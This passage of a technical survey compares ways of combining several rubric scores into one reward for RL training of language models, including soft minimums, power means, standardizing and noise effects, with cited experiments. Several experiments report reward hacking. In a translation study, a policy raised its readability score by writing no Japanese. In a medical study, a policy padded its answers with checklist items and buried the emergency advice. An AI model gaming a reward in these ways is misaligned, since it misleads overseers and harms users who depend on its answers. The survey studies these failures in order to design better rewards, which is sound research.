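The bracket is negative whenever $s_i$ is more than $\tau$ above the aggregate, so better compliance with that rule lowers the reward. In the example at $\tau = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.37 + 0.30 = 0.67, and all three good scores are above it. The derivative for the rule at 0.9 is about −0.05. If the policy raised all three good scores to 1.0, its reward would fall from 0.37 to 0.34. If the lowest score stays at 0.2 and the other three are equal, the reward is highest when those three are at about 0.68, so training would lower the scores of a policy that had mastered those three rules.

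Scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem at temperatures of 1 or more, because no score can then exceed the aggregate by more than $\tau$. But at those temperatures the formula does little to protect the weakest rule. Pure pass/fail scores also avoid the problem, because the reward then depends only on the number of failures and falls as that number rises.

The log-mean-exp does not have this fault, because its derivatives are the weights themselves, which are never negative. Asadi and Littman also prove that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. The softmax-weighted average can change by more. In the example at $\tau = 0.3$, raising the lowest score by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 changes the average by 0.012. This can cause instability when a learning algorithm feeds the average back into its own estimates. In a two-state problem studied by Asadi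 and Littman, a standard algorithm kept jumping between two solutions when it used the softmax-weighted average. With the log-mean-exp, there was only one solution and the estimates moved toward it quickly. A reward computed once per response has no such feedback loop, so this instability does not affect rule scores, but the derivative of the softmax-weighted average can still be negative.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the mirror-image form of the softmax-weighted average to train a model that finds errors in reasoning steps. The paper derives the equivalent derivative and points out that it can reverse an update. To fix this, it treats the weights as constants during differentiation, which raised the model's average score at locating errors from 62.5 to 64.3. This fix cannot be used with GRPO, which uses only the value of the reward, because that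 value is itself lower for the better response.

### An adversary who pays to reweight the rules

The log-mean-exp is also the solution to a small game, which explains its good behavior. An adversary sees the scores of one response and chooses weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$, which must be nonnegative and sum to one, to make the weighted average as low as possible. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays a fee of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for moving away from them:

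$$R(y) = \min_q \left[\sum_i q_i s_i + \tau \sum_i q_i \log(m q_i)\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ equal to a common constant, which enforces the condition that the weights sum to one, gives $q_i \propto e^{-s_i/\tau}$. The adversary's best choice is therefore the weights $w_i$. If $C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}$, then $\log(m w_i) = -s_i/\tau - \log C$, and the penalty $\tau\sum_i w_i \log(m w_i)$ equals $-\sum_i w_i s_i - \tau \log C$. Adding the weighted average of the scores cancels the first term and leaves $-\tau \log C$, the log-mean-exp.

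In the example at $\tau = 0.3$, the adversary lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.37 and incurs a penalty of 0.14 for reweighting, for a total of 0.51. Putting all the weight on the lowest score would lower the average to 0.20 but raise the penalty to 0.42, for a total of 0.62, which is worse for the adversary. With no penalty, the adversary always puts all the weight on the lowest score, and with a very large penalty, the weights stay nearly equal.

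The softmax-weighted average is the soft minimum without the penalty for moving the weights away from uniform. With the penalty included, the adversary's weights are already optimal, so a tiny change in them has no first-order effect on the total, and raising a score affects the soft minimum only directly. Without the penalty, the change in weights also affects the average, and can lower it by more than the better score raises it.

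Unlike the adversary in the game for the minimum of averages, this one picks new weights for every response, so a good response cannot make up for a bad one.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same formula for a related problem. They consider one reward whose true value is uncertain, for instance because several reward models trained for the same purpose disagree about a response. Their adversary chooses a probability distribution over the possible rewards and pays for departing from the distribution that the designer believes. The resulting pessimistic reward is

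$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

which becomes the log-mean-exp when the distribution consists of $m$ equally likely scores and $\beta = \tau$. Expanding it for large $\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the third central moment, which measures skew. Three existing methods for combining reward models turn out to be special cases: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

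Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version as a default, because an ensemble of three to ten reward models is too small to estimate the later terms well. For rule scores, where the $m$ numbers are the complete list of inputs and not a sample, that reason does not apply, and the approximation has costs. On the example response it gives 0.61 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.53 at $\tau = 0.3$, close to the exact values. At $\tau = 0.05$ it gives −0.08, which is below every one of the four scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess pessimism themselves. The approximation also shares the fault of the softmax-weighted average, since its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is

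$$\frac{1}{m}\left[1 - \frac{s_i - \mu}{\tau}\right],$$

and this is negative for any score more than $\tau$ above the mean.

The analogy between uncertain rewards and multiple rules is imperfect. When reward models trained for the same purpose disagree, at least one must be wrong, and pessimism guards against those that score too high, but rule scores may disagree because the response met some rules and broke others. The adversary in the log-mean-exp moves weight toward low scores whether or not their models are reliable. It therefore reduces the reward a policy can gain by inflating a high score and increases the reward it can gain by inflating the lowest one.

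Pessimism is also a choice, since uncertainty alone doesn't require it. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, a soft maximum that favors responses with uncertain rewards. They prefer the pessimistic version because they want to limit reward hacking. For simplicity, they set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two do different jobs. If we did the same for rule scores, the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would put more than 99.999 percent of the weight in the example on the lowest score.

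### Power means and the geometric mean

Another family of soft minimums works with ratios between scores instead of differences. The power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean with exponent $p = 1$ is the average, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it tends to the geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_m)^{1/m}$, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it tends to the minimum. The example response scores 0.56 under the geometric mean and 0.46 under the harmonic mean. For negative $p$, taking the power mean is equivalent to taking the logarithm of each score, applying the log-mean-exp with $\tau = -1/p$, and exponentiating the result.

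In a power mean with exponent $p$, offsetting a small loss in a low score takes a gain in a high score that is $(s_{\text{high}}/s_{\text{low}})^{1-p}$ times as large. With the geometric mean ($p = 0$), a small loss at 0.2 takes 3.5 times as large a gain at 0.7 to offset. A loss at 0.02 takes 35 times as large a gain, although the gap between the scores only grows from 0.5 to 0.68. Using the ratio of the scores in this way makes sense if they have a meaningful zero. It doesn't work for logits, which can be negative. The geometric mean also doesn't help with pass/fail scores, because a single zero makes it zero, so all responses that fail at least one rule tie, as they do under the strict minimum.

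*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares the geometric mean and a log-sum-exp with the plain average in training. Its policies edit drug molecules to improve some properties while keeping others stable, and software predicts each property. One variant combines the property scores with a geometric mean and passes the result to GRPO. The other first converts the scores on each property into advantages within the group, then combines these as $-\log \sum_i e^{-A_i}$. Apart from an additive constant, this is the log-mean-exp at a temperature of 1. Because the advantages are measured in standard deviations within the group, this temperature is much stricter than a temperature of 1 on scores between 0 and 1.

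For a policy based on Mistral 7B, the share of molecules that met the requirements was as follows (in percent):

| Aggregation | GRPO on combined scores | Separate advantages per property |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Average | 24.2 | 9.5 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | – |
| Log-sum-exp | – | 37.3 |
| The same, with rescaled scores | 48.9 | 47.0 |

Training on the average made the policy worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, it also reduced the similarity between the edited molecules and the originals from 0.58 to 0.35, while the geometric mean kept it at 0.58. The new formulas alone improved on the policy without reinforcement learning by 4 to 6 points, and putting the properties on a common scale between 0 and 1 added another 9 to 10. The comparison covers one model on tasks close to its training data and omits the strict minimum, so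 it supports using some form of soft minimum but doesn't show how soft it should be.

The geometric mean becomes very sensitive near zero. The derivative of its logarithm is $1/(m s_i)$, which grows without limit as $s_i$ shrinks. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, met this problem when training a model to answer search queries on the Chinese platform RedNote. They use a geometric mean for the criteria that an answer must not fail, such as factual grounding and correct format, and add a small constant $\delta$ to each score:

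$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}.$$

The sensitivity is then at most $1/(m\delta)$. The reward is $B$ times an ordinary weighted average of softer criteria such as conciseness, so high scores on those criteria add little when $B$ is low. In a live test, the full system reduced repeated searches by 2.81 percent compared with the model it replaced, but the test does not isolate the effect of the formula.

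Because of the exponent $1/m$, such a gate reduces the reward less when there are more criteria. With four criteria and $\delta = 0.001$, a response that scores 0 on one and 1 on the others gets a $B$ of 0.18. With ten criteria it gets 0.50, so completely failing a criterion the designer considered essential only halves the reward. Wu and colleagues describe the gate as strongly suppressing the reward in such cases, but this is true only when there are few criteria or $\delta$ is very small.

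### Averaging the lowest few scores

A designer can also average the $k$ lowest scores. Setting $k = 1$ gives the minimum, and $k = m$ gives the average of all the scores. The example response gets 0.45 for $k = 2$ and 0.57 for $k = 3$. In finance, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called the *conditional value at risk*. Hahami and colleagues suggest it for uncertain rewards with extreme outliers, where exponentials become unstable.

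This formula also corresponds to an adversary that chooses the weights, but with a cap of $1/k$ on each weight instead of a penalty. With $k = 2$, a rule model that wrongly gives a very low score can therefore receive at most half of the total weight. Among the $k$ lowest scores, a gain in one offsets an equal loss in another, as under an average, while raising any other score does not change the reward. The weights still jump when two scores change places, as they do under the minimum. With pass/fail scores, ties are less common than under the minimum but still occur. For $k = 2$, one failure gives a reward of 0.5, and two or more all give 0.

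An advantage of $k$ is that it has no units, whereas $\tau$ has to match the scale of the scores. It also makes the reward less dependent on the length of the rubric. All the formulas so far return $x$ for a response that scores $x$ on every rule, so their outputs have a common interpretation. Suppose a response scores 0.1 on one rule and 1.0 on all the others. The table shows the uniform score that would earn the same reward:

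| Formula | 4 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Log-mean-exp, τ = 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Log-mean-exp, τ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Average of the 2 lowest | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding six easy rules to the rubric reduces the penalty for the one serious failure under every smooth formula here. Under the geometric mean with ten rules, the response with that failure scores higher than one that gets 0.75 on every rule. Adding criteria without lowering the temperature therefore makes a failure on any one of them count for less.

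### Sums of concave utilities

The last approach transforms each score separately and adds the results, $R(y) = \sum_i f(s_i)$, where $f$ is increasing and concave, so its slope falls as the score rises. Raising a low score by 0.1 therefore increases $R$ more than raising a high score by 0.1. The exchange rate between a low and a high score is the ratio of the slopes, $f'(s_{\text{low}})/f'(s_{\text{high}})$.

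Most of the earlier formulas rank responses in the same order as some member of this family. Skalse and Abate list the utility functions that economists commonly use for risk aversion, including the exponential and the isoelastic. Summing exponential utilities, $-e^{-s_i/\tau}$, ranks responses in the same order as the log-mean-exp, since each is an increasing function of the other. Summing isoelastic utilities, which are powers or logarithms of the scores, gives the same order as a power mean.

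Two aggregations that rank responses in the same order can still train a model differently, because GRPO also uses the distances between rewards. For responses A to D at $\tau = 0.1$, the log-mean-exp gives advantages of −1.65, 1.02, 0.46 and 0.17, while the sum of exponentials gives −1.73, 0.68, 0.57 and 0.47. The differences among the acceptable responses are much smaller with the sum because it puts the one bad response so far from the others. The outer logarithm in the log-mean-exp prevents this by reducing that distance.

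Work on AI safety used such sums before rubric rewards existed. At a 2021 workshop, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed several concave functions for agents with conflicting objectives. Their argument against the strict minimum was that it could paralyze an agent. With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes things worse by at least one of them, so doing nothing would usually win. Their best-performing function was SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion":

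$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0, \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

SFELLA penalizes losses exponentially and rewards gains logarithmically, so further gains always add some value. An earlier function used the exponential everywhere, which left an agent with almost no incentive to pursue gains once an objective was well above zero. At $x = 3$, the slope of SFELLA is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the exponential.

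Smith and colleagues tested the functions in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to deliver bottles without leaving dropped ones behind, with separate rewards for the task and for avoiding side effects. SFELLA learned faster than the leading method at the time, which first brings the side-effect reward up to a fixed threshold and then pursues the task. The agents were simple programs that chose among a few moves, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

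SFELLA's behavior depends on where zero lies. Probabilities are never negative, so if rule scores are probabilities, only the logarithmic half applies. The exchange rate between a score of 0 and a score of 1 is then only 2, which is close to an average. Logits suit SFELLA better because zero marks an even split between "Yes" and "No". The exchange rate between logits of −3 and 3 is about 80. But at a logit of −15 the slope exceeds three million, so one confident "No" from a judge would outweigh all the other scores. Summing the logarithms of sigmoids avoids this because the slope of the log-sigmoid never exceeds 1.

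## How score scales and noise decide which rule is lowest

The minimum compares scores from different rule models, so a 0.7 for tone has to mean roughly the same as a 0.7 for safety. This matters less with an average. If one rule model starts scoring everything 0.2 higher, every response's average rises by the same amount, and GRPO removes the increase when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Under the minimum, the same shift can change which rule sets the reward and which response scores highest.

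One kind of change is harmless. For any strictly increasing function $\phi$,

$$\min_i \phi(s_i) = \phi\left(\min_i s_i\right),$$

so applying the same function to all the scores leaves the ranking of responses as it was. Converting every logit into a probability is an example, although it does change the distances between rewards, and with them GRPO's advantages. The guarantee ends when each rule gets its own function. Suppose response X scores 0.5 and 0.7 on two rules, and response Y scores 0.6 and 0.55. Y wins, 0.55 to 0.5. If the second rule model's scores were half as large, X would win, 0.35 to 0.275, even though that model still ranks the two responses in the same order.

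The log-mean-exp has a milder version of this problem, because lowering a rule's scores has the same effect as raising its importance weight. At $\tau = 0.1$, scoring a rule 0.3 too low is equivalent to multiplying its weight by $e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$.

### A rule model that never scores above 0.6

Suppose three rule models score four good responses, and the tone model never gives more than 0.6, however good the tone (the numbers are invented):

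| Response | Accuracy | Safety | Tone | Average | Minimum | Advantage (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.59 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +1.34 |

All four responses have equally good tone, and the 0.01 differences between their tone scores are noise. But tone is the lowest-scoring rule for every response, so this noise alone determines the advantages. D gets the largest advantage even though it has the lowest scores for accuracy and safety.

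Dividing the tone scores by their ceiling of 0.6 would fix this example. The minimums would become 0.92, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.70, with A first and D last. A designer could find each rule model's ceiling by running it on a fixed set of responses that people consider excellent.

A rule model whose scores are too high causes the opposite problem. If the safety model gives dangerous responses 0.7 and another rule's score is usually 0.6, the safety score rarely sets the minimum, and the policy can break the safety rule without lowering its reward.

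### Reward models without a zero point

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses, where people have marked which of the two they prefer. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_2$ to $y_1$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big).$$

Only the difference between the two scores appears here, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The training data therefore cannot determine $C(x)$, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum and the median of several reward models "meaningless".

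For example, suppose a helpfulness model scores responses A and B at 2.0 and 0.5, and a harmlessness model scores them at 0.0 and 1.0. B has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.0. A second harmlessness model that scores everything 2 points higher fits the preference data equally well, but using it gives A the higher minimum, 2.0 against 0.5. Averaging the scores instead puts A ahead by 0.25 with either harmlessness model.

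Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant with a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and the rejected response. This pulls each pair's scores toward opposite sides of zero. The method suits their purpose of combining several models trained on the same preferences. It works less well for combining different rules, because zero then means "about as good as the responses in the training data". If both training responses to a risky question were dangerous, a response with a harmlessness score of zero may be dangerous too. Models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a statement is factual, and judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to a criterion don't have this problem, though both can still be too strict or too generous.

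*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, giving $r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}})$. The constant $C(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. Zero now means "as good as the reference", and the sigmoid of the difference is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Scores for different rules then have a common meaning, provided the references are comparably good.

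The right reference score depends on the rule. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", which are safe for any prompt. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. When they trained on both properties at once, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile to give helpfulness somewhat more influence. Adjusting references would also work with a minimum, since raising a rule's reference makes the rule harder to satisfy, which lowers its centered scores and makes it bind more often. Designers can use this to express a rule's importance, whereas multiplying scores by weights backfires.

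Wang and colleagues summed the log-sigmoids of the centered scores instead of taking their minimum. This is a sum of concave utilities, and it behaves like a soft minimum. If people judge each property independently, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every property. A response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a joint probability of 0.81, and one with 0.45 and 0.99 has a joint probability of 0.45, although their logits have the same total. In training, the method beat the best weighted sum of raw scores at every strength of the KL penalty. In an ablation on helpfulness alone, centering without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because a constant per prompt cancels when there is only one reward. The constants do not cancel in a minimum over several rewards, so centering matters there even without the log-sigmoid.

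### Standardizing and ranking within the group

Reference responses take extra computation, and many recipes instead adjust the scores using only the current group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each rule's scores before combining them, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO standardizes only after adding up the scores, which loses information. With two responses and two pass/fail rules, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response meets one more rule than the other or two more. Standardizing first makes the advantages twice as large when the difference is two rules.

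Standardizing also stops the rule with the most variable scores from dominating a sum. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a policy based on Llama 3.2 learned to raise its readability score by writing no Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 35.6 percent of comparisons. That rose to 68.8 percent when the researchers standardized each reward separately. They also prove that shifting each reward by its own constant, or multiplying it by its own positive factor, doesn't change the resulting ranking. These changes don't affect a minimum of standardized scores either, because each standardized score stays the same. Standardizing therefore removes both the unknown constant $C(x)$ and any difference in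 units.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) therefore standardizes each criterion's scores and then takes their log-mean-exp or strict minimum. But standardizing causes problems too, and some are worse for a minimum than for an average.

Normalizing each rule's scores per prompt amplifies small differences. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that it effectively divides each rule's weight by the standard deviation of its scores on that prompt, so a rule whose scores hardly vary gets a large weight. The effect is slight for pass/fail scores in groups of four, where any nonzero standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58. It matters more for graded scores, where small variation may be only noise.

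Standardizing scores within a group also removes their absolute level. If every response in a group is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a high standardized safety score. The penalty for a failure also depends on how the other responses did. In a group of 16, the only response that breaks a rule gets −3.87 for that rule, while a response that breaks a rule along with 14 others gets −0.26. The minimum therefore selects the most unusual failure, which may not be the most serious one.

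When all responses in a group score the same on a rule, designers who use a minimum should leave that rule out for that group. Its standardized scores are all zero, which adds nothing to an average but caps the minimum at zero, so all responses that are above average on every other rule tie. The problem is worse with the scaling in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ordering lists of recommended items. It maps each objective's lowest score in the group to 0 and its highest to 1, then applies a small positive floor, so an objective that is constant within the group gets the floor value for every response. This multiplies every reward by the same factor in the geometric mean that the method uses, but a minimum would give every response the floor as its reward.

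Ranking goes further than standardizing. Replacing each score with its position in the group removes the effect of any increasing function, including one that squeezes all good scores together. It also removes all information about the size of the differences. For the four responses scored by the strict tone model, the minimums are:

| Response | Raw scores | Tone divided by 0.6 | Standardized | Ranked (4 is best) |
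|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.92 | −1.34 | 1 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 2 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.45 | 2 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | −1.60 | 1 |

Standardizing moves D to last place but leaves A third, and ranking ties A with D. A has the best accuracy and safety scores and loses only because noise made its tone score the lowest of the four. Neither method detects that the differences in tone are meaningless. Dividing by the known ceiling works better because it uses information from outside the group.

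### Reward gains and clipping

Fan and colleagues tested whether putting criteria on a common scale improves rankings. Two judges scored responses whose correct labels were known, and the researchers averaged each response's scores over the criteria. They then counted the groups in which the averages ranked the responses exactly by how many criteria each truly met. The PointRubric dataset had 417 groups. The RubricHub-6 dataset had 565 groups of six responses, with 16 criteria per prompt and labels from AI models.

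A criterion's influence on such an average depends on the gap between the judge's typical scores for met and unmet responses. The researchers call this gap the *reward gain*:

$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{unmet}}.$$

The first term is the judge's average logit over the responses that truly meet criterion $k$, and the second is its average over those that don't. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the gains had a mean of 21.95 and a variance of 86.2 (a standard deviation of 9.3). A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one whose gain is one standard deviation below it.

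The obvious remedy is to equalize the gains. Using the true labels, Fan and colleagues shifted and rescaled each criterion so that unmet responses averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. The share of fully correct rankings fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent, and with logits it fell for both judges on both datasets:

| Treatment before averaging | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
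|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw logits) | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Equal gains | 70.26 | 12.39 | 79.14 | 21.95 |
| Ranking within each criterion | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Clipping from above only | 77.46 | 16.11 | 86.57 | 40.53 |
| Clipping from both sides | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Their explanation is that rescaling amplifies noise. A score consists of a base level, the gain if the response meets the criterion, and a residual. Dividing by the gain also divides the residual. A typical residual of 3 logits becomes 0.1 on a criterion with a gain of 30, but 1 on a criterion with a gain of 3, which is as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and missing it. Unequal gains do cause errors. With Mistral-7B, the raw averages correctly ordered 99.00 percent of pairs in which the imbalance favored the better response, but only 86.44 percent of those in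 which it favored the worse one. Removing the imbalance, however, caused more errors than it prevented.

Criteria that were not rescaled may explain part of the drop. When all responses in a group met a criterion, or all missed it, the researchers could not estimate a gain, so they kept its raw logits. Noise of a few logits on such a criterion can outweigh several rescaled criteria, whose levels differ by only 1. This affected at least one criterion in 114 PointRubric groups and 444 RubricHub-6 groups.

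Fan and colleagues' own method, *dual-center clipping*, limits extreme scores without rescaling the rest. It pools all the logits in a group, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. Scores below the lower median move up to it, and scores above the upper median move down to it. Most of the improvement comes from the upper limit, which prevents one extremely high score from lifting a bad response. Across all 1,964 rankings, clipping on both sides got 1,007 right and clipping only from above got 1,004. The choice of judge mattered more than the formula, since with raw logits, switching from Mistral-7B to Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of correct rankings by 10 to 22 percentage points.

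The researchers also used the clipped scores to train Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria. Over three runs, its average score on the WritingBench test rose from 43.3 to 52.2. Training on raw logits gave 45.8, and training on probabilities gave 48.5.

All these experiments average the scores. Fan and colleagues did not test a minimum, and they measured success by the number of criteria met, whereas optimizing a minimum means raising the lowest score. Some consequences of using a minimum can still be derived mathematically.

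Under a minimum, the base levels matter as well as the gains. Suppose one rule's logits are −15 for unmet and +15 for met, and another's are −5 and +5. The second rule sets the minimum on every response that meets both. If a response misses only one of the two, it always ranks lower for missing the first, whichever rule is more important. Equalizing the gains would correct this if there were no noise. But amplified noise would probably do more damage under a minimum than under an average, because a minimum passes on the most negative residual at full size, whereas an average over 16 criteria divides it by 16.

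Dual-center clipping would help a minimum very little. It applies the same limits to all criteria, so the minimum of the clipped scores is just the clipped minimum, which can create ties but never reverse an order. In one PointRubric group, a response that met three criteria had a lower average than one that met a single criterion, because Qwen3.6-27B gave the first −6.25 and the second −4.125 on a criterion that both had missed. The lower limit of −3.75 removed that difference and corrected the ranking by average. Under a minimum, both responses would get −3.75. The upper limit, which accounted for most of the benefit to the average, guards against a problem that the minimum doesn't have. Clipping the low end would at least keep one extreme "No" from dominating the standard deviation in GRPO.

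### Noise lowers the minimum

Even when all rule models share a scale, random errors push the minimum down, because it selects the score with the most unfavorable error. For two rules with the same true score and independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the size of the effect follows from

$$\min(s_1, s_2) = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2}.$$

The minimum of two scores equals their mean minus half their absolute difference. If both rules have the same true score and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is right on average, but the absolute difference averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The minimum is therefore too low by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. This bias grows to $1.03\sigma$ for four rules and $1.54\sigma$ for ten. If $\sigma = 0.1$, a response with a true score of 0.8 on each of ten rules gets an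 average minimum of 0.65, while a log-mean-exp with $\tau = 0.3$ would average about 0.785.

GRPO would remove a bias that was the same for every response, but this bias is largest for balanced responses, which have many scores close to the lowest. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a response that would score 0.6 on each of ten rules without noise gets a minimum of about 0.45 on average. One that would score 0.5 on one rule and 0.9 on the other nine gets almost exactly 0.5, because the other nine scores rarely fall below the lowest one. The noise reverses the order of the two responses and penalizes the balanced one, which the minimum is supposed to favor.

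Ensembles of reward models trained for the same purpose are close to the case of equal true scores. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five such models, with their constants fixed, and found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They don't say whether this bias was the reason.

Noisy rule models also give the lowest score more often than reliable ones. If ten rules have equal true scores and one model's errors are four times as large as the others', that model gives the lowest score a little over a third of the time, compared with a tenth if all the models were equally noisy. Taking the minimum does not correct for this, but a designer who knows which models are noisy can reduce their weight.

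Montero and colleagues measured this in training. They took a 3-billion-parameter policy and a medical rubric, chose the criterion that was consistently the weakest, and flipped its pass/fail verdicts at random. Its weight in the aggregate, as a multiple of an equal share, changed as follows:

| Verdicts flipped | Soft minimum | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 25 percent | 1.12 | 1.70 |
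| 50 percent | 1.19 | 2.10 |

When half of the verdicts were flipped, the criterion contained no information, but the strict minimum still gave it twice an equal share. Without flips, this weakest criterion got slightly less than an equal share, probably because standardizing had removed its low average score.

The policies didn't get measurably worse, with HealthBench scores within 0.008 of those from training on clean verdicts. Most trained policies in the study scored between 0 and 0.25. Randomly flipped verdicts don't favor any particular kind of response, so they slow learning without biasing it. Errors that depend on a feature of the response, such as its length, are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce that feature.

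## Whether strict aggregation stops rules from being traded away

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether strict aggregation prevents compensation. The researchers trained policies on the same medical criteria, combined in different ways, then graded the answers on criteria not used in training.

### Medical answers under a weighted sum

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a dataset whose medical rubrics typically have 20 to 30 criteria. A small model, Doubao-mini, marked each criterion as pass or fail. GRPO training ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty, comparing eight answers per prompt. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

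They graded the trained policies on HealthBench with two scores. *Coverage* uses rubrics written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria from practicing physicians, which cover whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. On physician-labeled examples, it agreed with the physicians almost as well as the average physician did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

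Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. Answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which is that the emergency referral must not be buried in too many words. Two judge models also compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 percent of the decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94 percent.

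The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 100. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and get a higher reward.

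### Grouping the same criteria

The remedy in the study is conjunctive aggregation, which gives credit only when a response meets every rule in a group. The method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and telling the patient where to go. If $G_k$ is a group and $W_k$ the total weight of its criteria, the reward is

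$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

With pass/fail scores, the product over a group equals its minimum. The judge reads the whole group and returns one verdict, without multiplying any scores.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the group no matter what else the answer contains. For one training prompt, from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups. The group on recognizing emergencies fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. Failure clauses can also cover harms that no criterion mentions. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8.

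To separate these changes, the researchers also trained a version that groups the original criteria without rewriting them. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
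| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
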